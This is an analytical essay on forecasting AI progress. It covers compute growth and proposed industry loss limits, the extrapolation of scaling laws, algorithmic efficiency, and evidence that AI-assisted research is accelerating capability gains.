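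Nesov does not treat this as certain. The scenario assumes that neither reinforcement learning nor any other advance makes AI valuable enough to justify much larger budgets. The slowdown could also be milder, because chip designers might accept lower profits and budgets would probably keep rising slowly, so that compute grew by perhaps 1.55× a year. But the chip industry pays for research out of its sales, and if those stopped growing, chips might improve more slowly.

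The $140 billion limit already looks too low. The five big technology companies are spending an average of about $150 billion each this year, and a company could put more than one year's investment into a training system. But when spending grows 3.5× a year, doubling the limit postpones the slowdown by only about six months.

The next table projects training compute along three paths, each starting from a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026. The middle path assumes that supply keeps growing 2.5× a year and that no run can use more than 10 per cent of the world's chips.

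| Path | Largest run in 2031 (FLOP) | Largest run in 2036 (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5× a year throughout | 3 × 10³⁰ | 10³⁴ |
| 5× a year until a run uses 10% of chips, then 2.5× | 6 × 10²⁹ | 6 × 10³¹ |
| 5 × 10²⁸ in 2028, then 1.4× a year | 1.4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |

The highest and lowest paths differ by a factor of about 20 in 2031 and more than 10,000 in 2036. Even on the lowest path, compute grows more than a hundredfold in five years. The highest path needs so large a share of chips that it is already doubtful by 2031 and physically implausible by 2036.

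### Stopping by choice

Developers could also stop increasing compute before they had to. The 2025 report lists tight regulation among the most credible reasons for a break in the trend, and in late 2026 the companies themselves began to propose limits.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of loss in pretraining, the text-prediction stage. He also called for shared limits across the industry, with perplexity as a common measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked AI companies to agree on such limits, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people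 AI can get*).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called for companies to coordinate the pace of development. In December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response to Pachocki and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. For example, it does not capture reinforcement learning.

Under a fixed limit on loss, pretraining runs could shrink. If algorithms improved 3× a year, a developer would need only a third as much pretraining compute to reach the limit as the year before, and companies could put their spare chips into reinforcement learning or serving customers. A limit on compute itself would hold the trend down more directly, but might do less to slow AI. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, prefers a limit on perplexity for this reason,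 since much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

None of these proposals is binding yet. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that OpenAI will struggle to get every leading developer to agree, and a company that held back alone would risk losing customers to the others. But the proposals come from people who decide how large the next training runs will be. A forecaster who projects the compute trend five or ten years ahead also assumes that these people will either fail to agree on a binding limit or keep raising it, and past growth in compute is no guide to whether they will.

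## Do scaling laws hold at compute beyond the range where they were fitted?

Growth in compute supports a forecast only if models keep improving with compute as they did before. On the paths above, the largest training run of 2036 would use between 700 and 10 million times as much compute as today's largest. Nobody can experiment at that scale yet, so forecasters have to extend a formula fitted to smaller models.

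### What seven orders of magnitude buy

Kaplan and colleagues summarised their experiments with a power law:

*L*(*C*) = (*C*₀/*C*)^0.05

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute, and *C*₀ is a constant of about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The formula applies when the developer splits compute optimally between model size and data. Since 10^0.05 is about 1.12, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11 per cent. An increase of seven orders of magnitude divides the loss by 10^0.35, or about 2.2. A loss of 4 would fall to about 1.8, which lowers perplexity from 55 to 6.

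This formula cannot hold forever, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers call the loss that even the best possible model would have the irreducible loss. Later scaling laws include it as a constant, *E*:

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A*/*C*^γ

Extra compute reduces only the second term, the excess loss.

### How a floor changes the forecast

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a law with a floor to more than 400 models. It has separate terms for the number of parameters, *N*, and the number of training tokens, *D*:

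*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) put the loss floor *E* at 1.69. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original results from a chart in the 2022 paper, refitted the same formula and got 1.82. The original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit.

The next table gives the lowest loss each version allows at a given compute. For comparison, it includes a power law without a floor, drawn through the refitted values at 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ FLOP, roughly the range of the experiments.

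| Compute (FLOP) | No floor | Floor of 1.69 (Hoffmann) | Floor of 1.82 (Besiroglu) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.93 | 2.92 | 2.93 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.60 | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| 10²¹ | 2.31 | 2.30 | 2.31 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.61 | 1.90 | 1.96 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.88 |
| 10²⁸ | 1.00 | 1.74 | 1.84 |

The three laws give losses within 2 per cent of each other up to 10²¹ FLOP. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the law without a floor gives a loss 18 per cent below that of the refitted law, and at 10²⁸ FLOP it gives little more than half the refitted law's loss. The two laws with floors stay within 6 per cent of each other in total loss, but at 10²⁸ FLOP the loss above the floor is 1.8 times as large in one as in the other.

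The law fitted without a floor has an exponent of 0.052, almost the same as Kaplan's, even though the values it was fitted to come from a formula with a floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published exponents and finds that nearly all studies that leave out the floor report about 0.05. In Hoffmann's law, the loss above the floor falls with an exponent of about 0.154. An exponent of 0.05 is therefore no evidence that the loss will keep falling at that rate.

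If the loss had no floor, seven more orders of magnitude of compute from 10²⁷ FLOP would divide it by 2.2 again. Under the refitted law, which has a floor, the same growth would lower the loss only from 1.86 to 1.82. The gap between the loss and the floor would still shrink by a factor of about 18. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that this gap might be the more meaningful measure, because a small reduction in loss near the floor could bring a large improvement in quality.

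Researchers do not know where the floor is. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, raises the sum of the two shrinking terms in Hoffmann's formula to a fitted power. This lowered the estimated floor from 0.45 to 0.03 on one set of training runs and from 1.75 to 1.14 on another. The paper does not conclude that the floor is close to zero. None of the runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so the researchers could not tell a constant from a term that shrinks very slowly.

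### The advice that failed

Hoffmann and colleagues asked how developers should divide additional compute between a larger model and more data. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended 5.5 times as many parameters and 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about 3.2 times.

DeepMind tested this against Gopher, its model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. It used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher scored 60.0 per cent.

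Kaplan's team went wrong partly because it used the same learning-rate schedule for every run. The schedule sets how parameter adjustments shrink as training proceeds, and using the same one throughout made short runs perform worse than they could have. Many of the team's models also had fewer than 100 million parameters. Videau and colleagues recount that later researchers traced more of the disagreement to how each team counted parameters and tuned its training.

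The broad result held, since loss still fell smoothly as compute grew. But dividing compute badly between parameters and training tokens wastes a larger share of it as scale increases. The refitted formula implies that a well-balanced run could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute. Kaplan's recipe, extended to 10²⁷ FLOP, gives a model of more than 100 trillion parameters trained on only about a trillion tokens. A balanced run could match that model's loss with 1 to 3 per cent of the compute.

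The same mistake had produced a false warning about where the trend would end. Kaplan and colleagues found that their formulas contradicted each other beyond about 9 × 10²³ FLOP. Their recipe added data so slowly that the loss predicted from compute fell below the lowest loss their other formula allowed for that much data. They conjectured that language models would reach their best possible performance at this point, with a loss of about 1.7, though they thought the compute figure could be ten times too high or too low. GPT-4 was later trained with more than 20 times as much compute as their estimate. If data grows as fast as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, the two formulas' predictions fall at nearly the same rate, and they contradict each other only at compute far beyond reach.

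Hoffmann's law also had errors in its details. At Chinchilla's scale, the published formula implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla had used 20. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula and got about 20, in line with the paper's other two methods. They also calculated that the paper's stated precision would have required some 600,000 training runs. Developers could safely use either paper to predict that larger runs would have lower loss, but not to choose the best design for those runs.

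### How far the tests reach

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a prediction of GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the smaller models' losses and made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began. It measured loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. The actual loss was very close to the prediction, though OpenAI gave no figure for the error. The smaller models' compute spanned about six orders of magnitude, so the extrapolation, at four orders of magnitude, was shorter than the fitted range.

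Xiao (2024), in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, fitted the same kind of formula to two training recipes, using five models for each. Both recipes soon departed from their predicted curves. The fits predicted that the second recipe would overtake the first at 4–5 × 10²¹ FLOP, but it did so at 2–3 × 10²⁰, less than a tenth of the predicted compute. A developer relying on the fits would have picked the wrong recipe for any run between those two scales.

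Several groups ran new tests in 2026. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to models of particle-physics data, then trained five larger models. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, predicted the loss of a language model with 7.4 billion parameters. Videau and colleagues held back three of their own runs of about 10²² FLOP and used them to compare Hoffmann's formula with their modified version.

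| Test | Compute beyond the fitted runs | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 10,000× | Close to the curve |
| *Predict before you train* | up to 113× | Errors of at most 0.66% |
| Xiao, second recipe | under 30× | Prediction failed |
| Videau and colleagues, Hoffmann's formula | about 10× | Average error of 5.2% |
| Videau and colleagues, modified formula | about 10× | Average error of 0.7% |
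| Xiao, first recipe | under 10× | Prediction failed |
| Chen and colleagues | 8× | On the predicted curve |

Distance beyond the fitted range does not alone explain which predictions succeeded. Hoffmann's formula explained over 99 per cent of the variation in loss among the smaller runs of Videau and colleagues, but its predictions for the larger runs were off by 5 per cent. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, refitted the formula to five published sets of language models, leaving out roughly the 10 per cent trained with the most compute. Its typical error on the excluded models ranged from about 2 to 10 per cent. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a literature survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce and those based on small models unreliable.

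If compute grows 5× a year, a five-year forecast needs a scaling law to hold for another 3.5 orders of magnitude, and a ten-year forecast needs it to hold for seven. GPT-4's test covers the first distance, but none of the tests comes close to the second. Slower growth in compute shortens both distances. They fall to 2.8 and 4.8 orders on the middle path in the last section, where a run can use no more than 10 per cent of the world's chips. On the slowest path they fall to 2.1 and 2.8, and GPT-4's test covers both.

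These comparisons overstate how accurate a long-range forecast would be, for two reasons. First, OpenAI controlled how it trained both the small models and the large one, but nobody knows how developers will train models in 2031. Second, as loss approaches its floor, the same percentage error in loss corresponds to a larger error in compute. Under the refitted law, a 1 per cent error in loss at 10²¹ FLOP is equivalent to misjudging compute by about 30 per cent. At 10²⁷ FLOP, where only about 2 per cent of the loss is above the floor, the same error is equivalent to misjudging compute by a factor of roughly 8 to 28.

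*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that uncertainty about the exponent causes more error the further the law is extrapolated. If the exponent is off by 0.01, the predicted excess loss is off by about 8 per cent after 3.5 orders of magnitude and 17 per cent after seven. Uncertainty about the loss floor adds further error.

### Training on the same data again

Hoffmann's scaling law was fitted to models that trained on each piece of text less than once on average. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10³⁴ FLOP would need at least 180 times the estimated stock of usable public text. Developers would have to repeat text or generate more, and the law does not cover either case.

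Bryant and Liu therefore treat the number of different examples and the total number seen as separate quantities. Their formula adds a term for overfitting, which happens when a model learns quirks of its training data that don't help with new text. For a fixed dataset, the formula implies a best model size, beyond which the lowest achievable loss rises even with unlimited compute. So the lowest loss a developer can reach in practice is higher than the irreducible loss and depends on how much distinct data the developer has.

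Bryant and Liu compared this formula with five others, and it had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 tests on held-back runs. But these tests went only modestly beyond the fitted data. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted another law for repeated data to models with 14 and 30 million parameters. The law predicted the loss of models up to 20 times larger, some of them trained on the same data 64 times, with a typical error of about 8 per cent. The largest of these models had 600 million parameters, whereas a balanced run of 10²⁷ FLOP would train one with about 3 trillion. The results make it plausible that the effect of repeating data follows a regular pattern, but they give little indication of what that pattern would be at 3 trillion parameters.

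### Laws whose slope changes

The slope of a scaling law can also change. In the original experiments, Kaplan and colleagues found a conspicuous lump in the loss curve where the best models went from one layer to two, and they left the one-layer models out of the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend at high compute, so projections from their smallest models differed from those based on larger ones.

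Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula made of several power laws joined by smooth bends. With one break, it is:

*L*(*C*) = *a* + *bC*^(−*c*₀) × (1 + (*C*/*d*)^(1/*f*))^(−*c*₁*f*)

The break is at compute *d*. Well below it, the excess loss falls with exponent *c*₀, and well above it with exponent *c*₀ + *c*₁. The value of *f* sets how gradual the change is. Caballero and colleagues found that a few breaks were usually enough to describe a model's behaviour and that their formula extrapolated accurately.

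However, it cannot reveal a break far beyond the data. If the exponent were to halve from 0.18 to 0.09 at 100 times the compute of the largest run, with *f* equal to 1, the break would change that run's excess loss by less than a tenth of a per cent. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) argues that extrapolation remains inherently uncertain despite results like Caballero's, and that a single best-fitting curve does not show this uncertainty.

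Some breaks from the trend come from the training recipe, and developers can fix them. In one of Xiao's experiments, the loss jumped above the trend at around 10²⁰ FLOP because training had become unstable. Either adding a normalisation step or lowering the learning rate for larger models restored a smooth curve. But Xiao never found out why one combination of changes that had helped small models fell behind at larger scale.

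A change of slope can also be an improvement. Chen and colleagues found that adding layers partway through training made the loss curve steeper, whereas researchers generally expect a new model design only to lower the whole curve. A standard model needed 1.55 times as much compute to match their model at 10²⁰ FLOP and 1.8 times at 1.2 × 10²¹. They project 2.7 times at 10²⁵, which is nearly four orders of magnitude beyond their largest run. A law fitted to today's designs could therefore underestimate, as well as overestimate, the performance of models in 2036.

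### What theory can say about the end

Kaplan and colleagues compared their results to the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature without describing individual molecules. Statistical mechanics explains the gas law from the behaviour of those molecules, and they hoped for a similar theory to explain their results. Forecasters might be able to use such a theory to work out where the power law stops holding.

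One family of theories derives scaling laws from the patterns in the data. Suppose that a model learns the most useful patterns first, and that the benefit of the *k*th pattern is proportional to 1/*k*^(1+α). A model with room for only *N* patterns then misses a total benefit roughly proportional to 1/*N*^α, so loss falls as a power law in model size. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) develops a more elaborate version that combines several power laws, so that the curve bends at the sizes people can train. Its method had an average error of 5.9 per cent on held-out results from Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

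Explanations like this account for the shape of the law better than for its exponents. Hoffmann and colleagues derived the form of their equation from general arguments that suggested exponents of about one half for both model size and data, but they measured 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data.

Jeon and Van Roy (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, derived a more rigorous result that supports increasing model size and data in equal proportion. Their proof applies to a network with one hidden layer that learns from artificial data and makes the best possible use of it. They assumed that the data is infinitely complex because real models had so far kept improving with scale. They point out that if the complexity were finite, a larger model would stop helping beyond some size.

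The theory therefore assumes that the power law has no end, and the evidence for that assumption is the same loss curves that a forecaster would want the theory to explain. To predict an end, researchers would need to know, independently of those curves, how many useful patterns human text contains and how quickly their usefulness declines. The theories make a smooth continuation more credible than a curve fit alone would, but they don't show whether a limit is more likely at 10²⁹ FLOP or at 10³⁴.

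### Reinforcement learning

All these laws and tests concern pretraining. In reinforcement learning, developers usually measure reward or the share of tasks a model completes, and neither necessarily tracks the loss in predicting text. A success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so progress on any fixed set of tasks must eventually level off. Further improvement then requires harder tasks that developers can still score reliably.

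Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning models also has a much shorter record, with only about two years of results, and the successful predictions for GPT-4 and the 2026 models do not cover it. If developers put most of their additional compute into this stage, a forecaster cannot expect to get the right loss by entering total compute into a pretraining law, because the law does not describe reinforcement learning.

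## Would a correct compute forecast also forecast what AI can do?

Researchers keep finding better training methods and better data, so a given amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. Forecasters combine this algorithmic progress with the growth in compute in a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If this year's methods need a third of the compute that last year's needed for the same performance, efficiency has tripled. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP with this year's methods would then match one of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP with last year's.

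Epoch AI's estimate that algorithms improve 3× a year is low compared with other recent estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates gains of about 6× a year. It also presents the statistical framework behind the ECI, which lets researchers compare models that weren't tested on the same benchmarks.

The next table combines both rates with the three compute paths to 2031 described earlier. It shows five-year growth in effective compute, in orders of magnitude, with the share due to efficiency in brackets.

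| Compute path | Growth in compute alone | With efficiency gains of 3× a year | With efficiency gains of 6× a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5× a year throughout | 3.5 | 5.9 (41%) | 7.4 (53%) |
| 5× until a run uses 10% of chips, then 2.5× | 2.8 | 5.2 (46%) | 6.7 (58%) |
| Slowdown after 2028 | 2.1 | 4.5 (53%) | 6.0 (64%) |

A forecaster who predicted compute perfectly could still be wrong about effective compute by a factor of 32 after five years by mistaking 3× annual growth in algorithmic efficiency for 6×. Mistaking 2.5× annual growth in compute for 5× would produce an error of the same size. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, which goes further than an even split between compute and algorithms.

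### What the efficiency gains consist of

Efficiency is harder to measure than compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained models on different combinations of public training recipes and public datasets, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. It compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses on different training data are not comparable. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, the total is about 44× in six years, or less than 2× a year.

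Their runs used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, about half as much as GPT-1. Some improvements help large models more than small ones, so a test with small models would miss part of the gain. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, has an advantage over the older LSTM design that grows with scale, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

Measured efficiency gains might also shrink if compute stopped growing, because they depend on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects this effect to be small, because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and compute grows little between measurements. Even over a year, in Davidson's invented example, a company would measure a 3× gain if it tripled its compute and a 2.5× gain if it held compute fixed.

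### Whether better algorithms need more compute

Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This can be true even if algorithms drove most of the gains, because researchers test new methods by training models, which requires chips. A forecast therefore depends on how much algorithmic progress would slow if compute growth slowed.

Suppose the growth rate of compute halves on a logarithmic scale, from 5× a year to about 2.2×. If efficiency still improves 6× a year, effective compute grows by 5.6 orders of magnitude in five years instead of 7.4. If the growth rate of efficiency halves too, effective compute grows by only 3.7 orders of magnitude.

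Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker assume the second case in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. With *A* as efficiency and *E* as the compute used for experiments, their equation is:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve, and λ reflects how much running more experiments helps. In the long run, efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. They also assume that training and experiments take fixed shares of a company's research compute. These assumptions give the proportional link described earlier, so halving the growth rate of research compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

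One test of part of this used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose roughly linearly with compute over about four orders of magnitude, although it levelled off somewhat at the highest levels of compute. Tenfold more compute multiplied the horizon by about 2.8. Most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the test did not examine whether algorithmic progress needs compute.

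Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, in which compute follows its past trend until about 2028 and then slows. They forecast that the slowdown will delay AI's ability to complete one-month tasks at 50 per cent reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay grows to the seven years mentioned earlier, because the tasks AI can complete that reliably are shorter to begin with, so more of the growth in their length comes after compute slows.

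They also tried adding human researchers to the equation. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6× a year, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50. So hiring people would barely weaken the link between compute and the time horizon. AI systems that do research could weaken it much more, because a company can add them far faster than it can hire people. The main model rules this out by assuming that labour, human or AI, never limits progress.

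### Capability sped up while the compute trend did not

Whitfill and colleagues treat the time horizon's growth rate as constant from 2019 to 2025. Epoch AI finds that this rate rose by 40 per cent in October 2024, and that the growth rate of the best ECI score rose by 90 per cent in April 2024. Training compute for the largest models shows no matching acceleration and kept growing at about 4–5× a year.

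The gap has since widened. *METR Time Horizons* puts the newer doubling time at about 3.5 months, or 10× a year, compared with 3.3× at the old seven-month pace. At the old pace, time horizons would have grown from GPT-5's 2.3 hours in August 2025 to about 10 hours by November 2026, when METR put GPT-6 Astra's at about a working week.

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and scored each curve on how well it predicted later results. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, best described the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the other models.

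Some of the advantage of reasoning models comes from the extra computation they do when answering a question, which the usual measure, training compute, excludes by definition. Developers also shifted training towards reinforcement learning, so the same amount of training compute could produce a different kind of improvement. A forecaster in 2023 with a perfect projection of training compute would still have missed the acceleration.

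The acceleration may not extend to every kind of work. The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

### METR's findings at Anthropic

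METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 looking for the causes of a later acceleration. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, staffing and training compute. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives their central estimate of the rate of progress since October 2025 as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They based this estimate mainly on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

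Including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would make the later rise look too steep, or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI's own work on research accounts for about 80 per cent of the present speed-up, and that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for that guess.

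Part of the apparent acceleration could be a single jump. dprkay (2026) refitted the published chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also fit well. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it is about five times as large. An unusually big increase in size brings future progress forward, but a company cannot repeat it every few months. METR rejects a jump as the whole explanation.

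The evidence also leaves open how much research compute contributed. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If Anthropic had increased both inputs by the same proportion, METR's 80 per cent would divide into about 44 per cent for AI labour and 36 per cent for research compute.

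That division assumes that each extra chip costs Anthropic the same as the last. If the cost of compute rises quickly as Anthropic adds more, Anthropic would have added less of it, and AI deserves more of the credit. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) reports that Tadepalli accepts this. Anthropic has not published the figures that would settle it. But if Tadepalli is roughly right, compute still drives progress, through thousands of experiments that the record of the largest training runs leaves out.

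### Could AI research bend the trend upward?

AI that speeds up AI research leads to better AI, which can speed up research further. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) gives the company's estimate of how far this had gone by September.

Doubling the pace of overall progress would imply a much larger boost to researchers' labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that if training compute grows no faster than before, algorithmic efficiency has to improve about two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally for finding better algorithms, and compute does not speed up, the boost to labour must be the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, so sustaining the faster pace takes ever more labour. Cotra's rough estimate for today is a tenfold boost,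 close to the twelvefold boost Anthropic's staff informally report. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Once AI does the research, whether progress compounds depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Davidson describes models that capture this in a ratio, *r*, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. With a fixed stock of chips, progress keeps accelerating if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below.

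Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI in which *r* is about 0.95 and labour is about two-thirds of the combined research input. Suppose AI replaces the human researchers, and doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the same chips can run. Compute for experiments stays fixed, so only labour feeds back into progress. The relevant ratio is then 0.67 × 0.95, or about 0.64, and by that estimate progress would slow down again.

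The ratio would have to be about 1.6 times as high to reverse the result. That is possible, because the calculation counts only the number of AI researchers and ignores improvements in their ability. The number of chips will also grow each year rather than staying fixed, so AI researchers could make progress much faster than people did even if *r* is below 1, but the pace would then depend on the growth of compute.

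METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, so a forecaster should take an upward bend seriously, at least in the near term. Nobody has observed such a loop long enough to know whether it would last five years, and we can't find out by fitting a trend to compute from the years before the loop began.

### The companies' loss curves

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki gives the losses of 13 OpenAI models trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same private sample of the company's code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37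 to 47 per cent.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the first rate and less than one at the second.

Loss changed little between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, as Mowshowitz notes. Over the same period, OpenAI's ECI score rose from about 126 to 152, largely because of reasoning models. In 2026, loss began falling much faster, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index broke from its trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers hypothesize that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

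Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in reply. Only its slope can be compared with that of OpenAI's curve, because each company measures loss on its own code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the following losses for OpenAI models and their scores on Anthropic's index.

| Model | Loss | AECI score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

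GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan still considers loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. The later stages of training account for the rest of the model's strength.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much models improve beyond what their falling loss predicts. Ivanov used 19 open reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to predict ECI score from loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52 per cent (95 per cent interval 35 to 75) of the rate at which the best open models improved overall. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' models, but if it does, even a perfect forecast of loss would miss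 about half of their improvement.

We also cannot confirm from the published curves that loss is still following the old scaling laws, because OpenAI plotted loss against date. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see it plotted against training compute. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that loss fell suddenly because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the fast decline reflects OpenAI catching up and will not last. Mowshowitz also mentions a worry that a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens distorted part of the curve.

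Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70 but does not list them. Lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the 2026 rate and nearly three years at the earlier rate. A forecaster who got the date right would still not know which abilities to expect. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

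### Does the straight line come from the scale?

A capability score has no natural unit, so a critic can argue that its steady rise reflects how researchers built the scale. Epoch AI's mathematics index shows the problem. Like Moss's analysis, it uses item response theory. With θ for a model's ability and *b* for a question's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

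Here *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If we replace ability with φ = e^θ and difficulty with δ = e^*b*, the formula becomes φ^*a*/(φ^*a* + δ^*a*), which gives each model the same probability of answering each question correctly as before. But if θ rises by equal steps each year, φ grows exponentially. Other substitutions would make progress appear to slow down with the same results. We cannot tell from the test answers which scale is right.

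The objection applies to accelerations too. Suppose a point on Anthropic's index always stood for the same percentage increase in effective compute. If compute grows 5× a year and efficiency 6×, effective compute grows 30× a year, and doubling that pace on a logarithmic scale means 900×. With compute still growing 5×, efficiency would have to improve 180× a year. Davidson mentions rumours of 10×. So either Anthropic's methods improved far faster than outsiders suspect, or gaining a point on the index now takes a smaller percentage increase in effective compute than it used to. Agreement between the ECI and the time horizon would not fully confirm either measure, because both draw heavily on coding tasks and could be distorted in the same way.

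The best reply is that a scale can be useful for forecasting without being natural. If researchers fix the scale first and new models continue to fit the trend line, the scale's design cannot explain the fit, because nobody knew those results when choosing it. The time horizon also has the advantage of being measured in the hours a skilled person needs, which an employer can interpret without any theory of intelligence.

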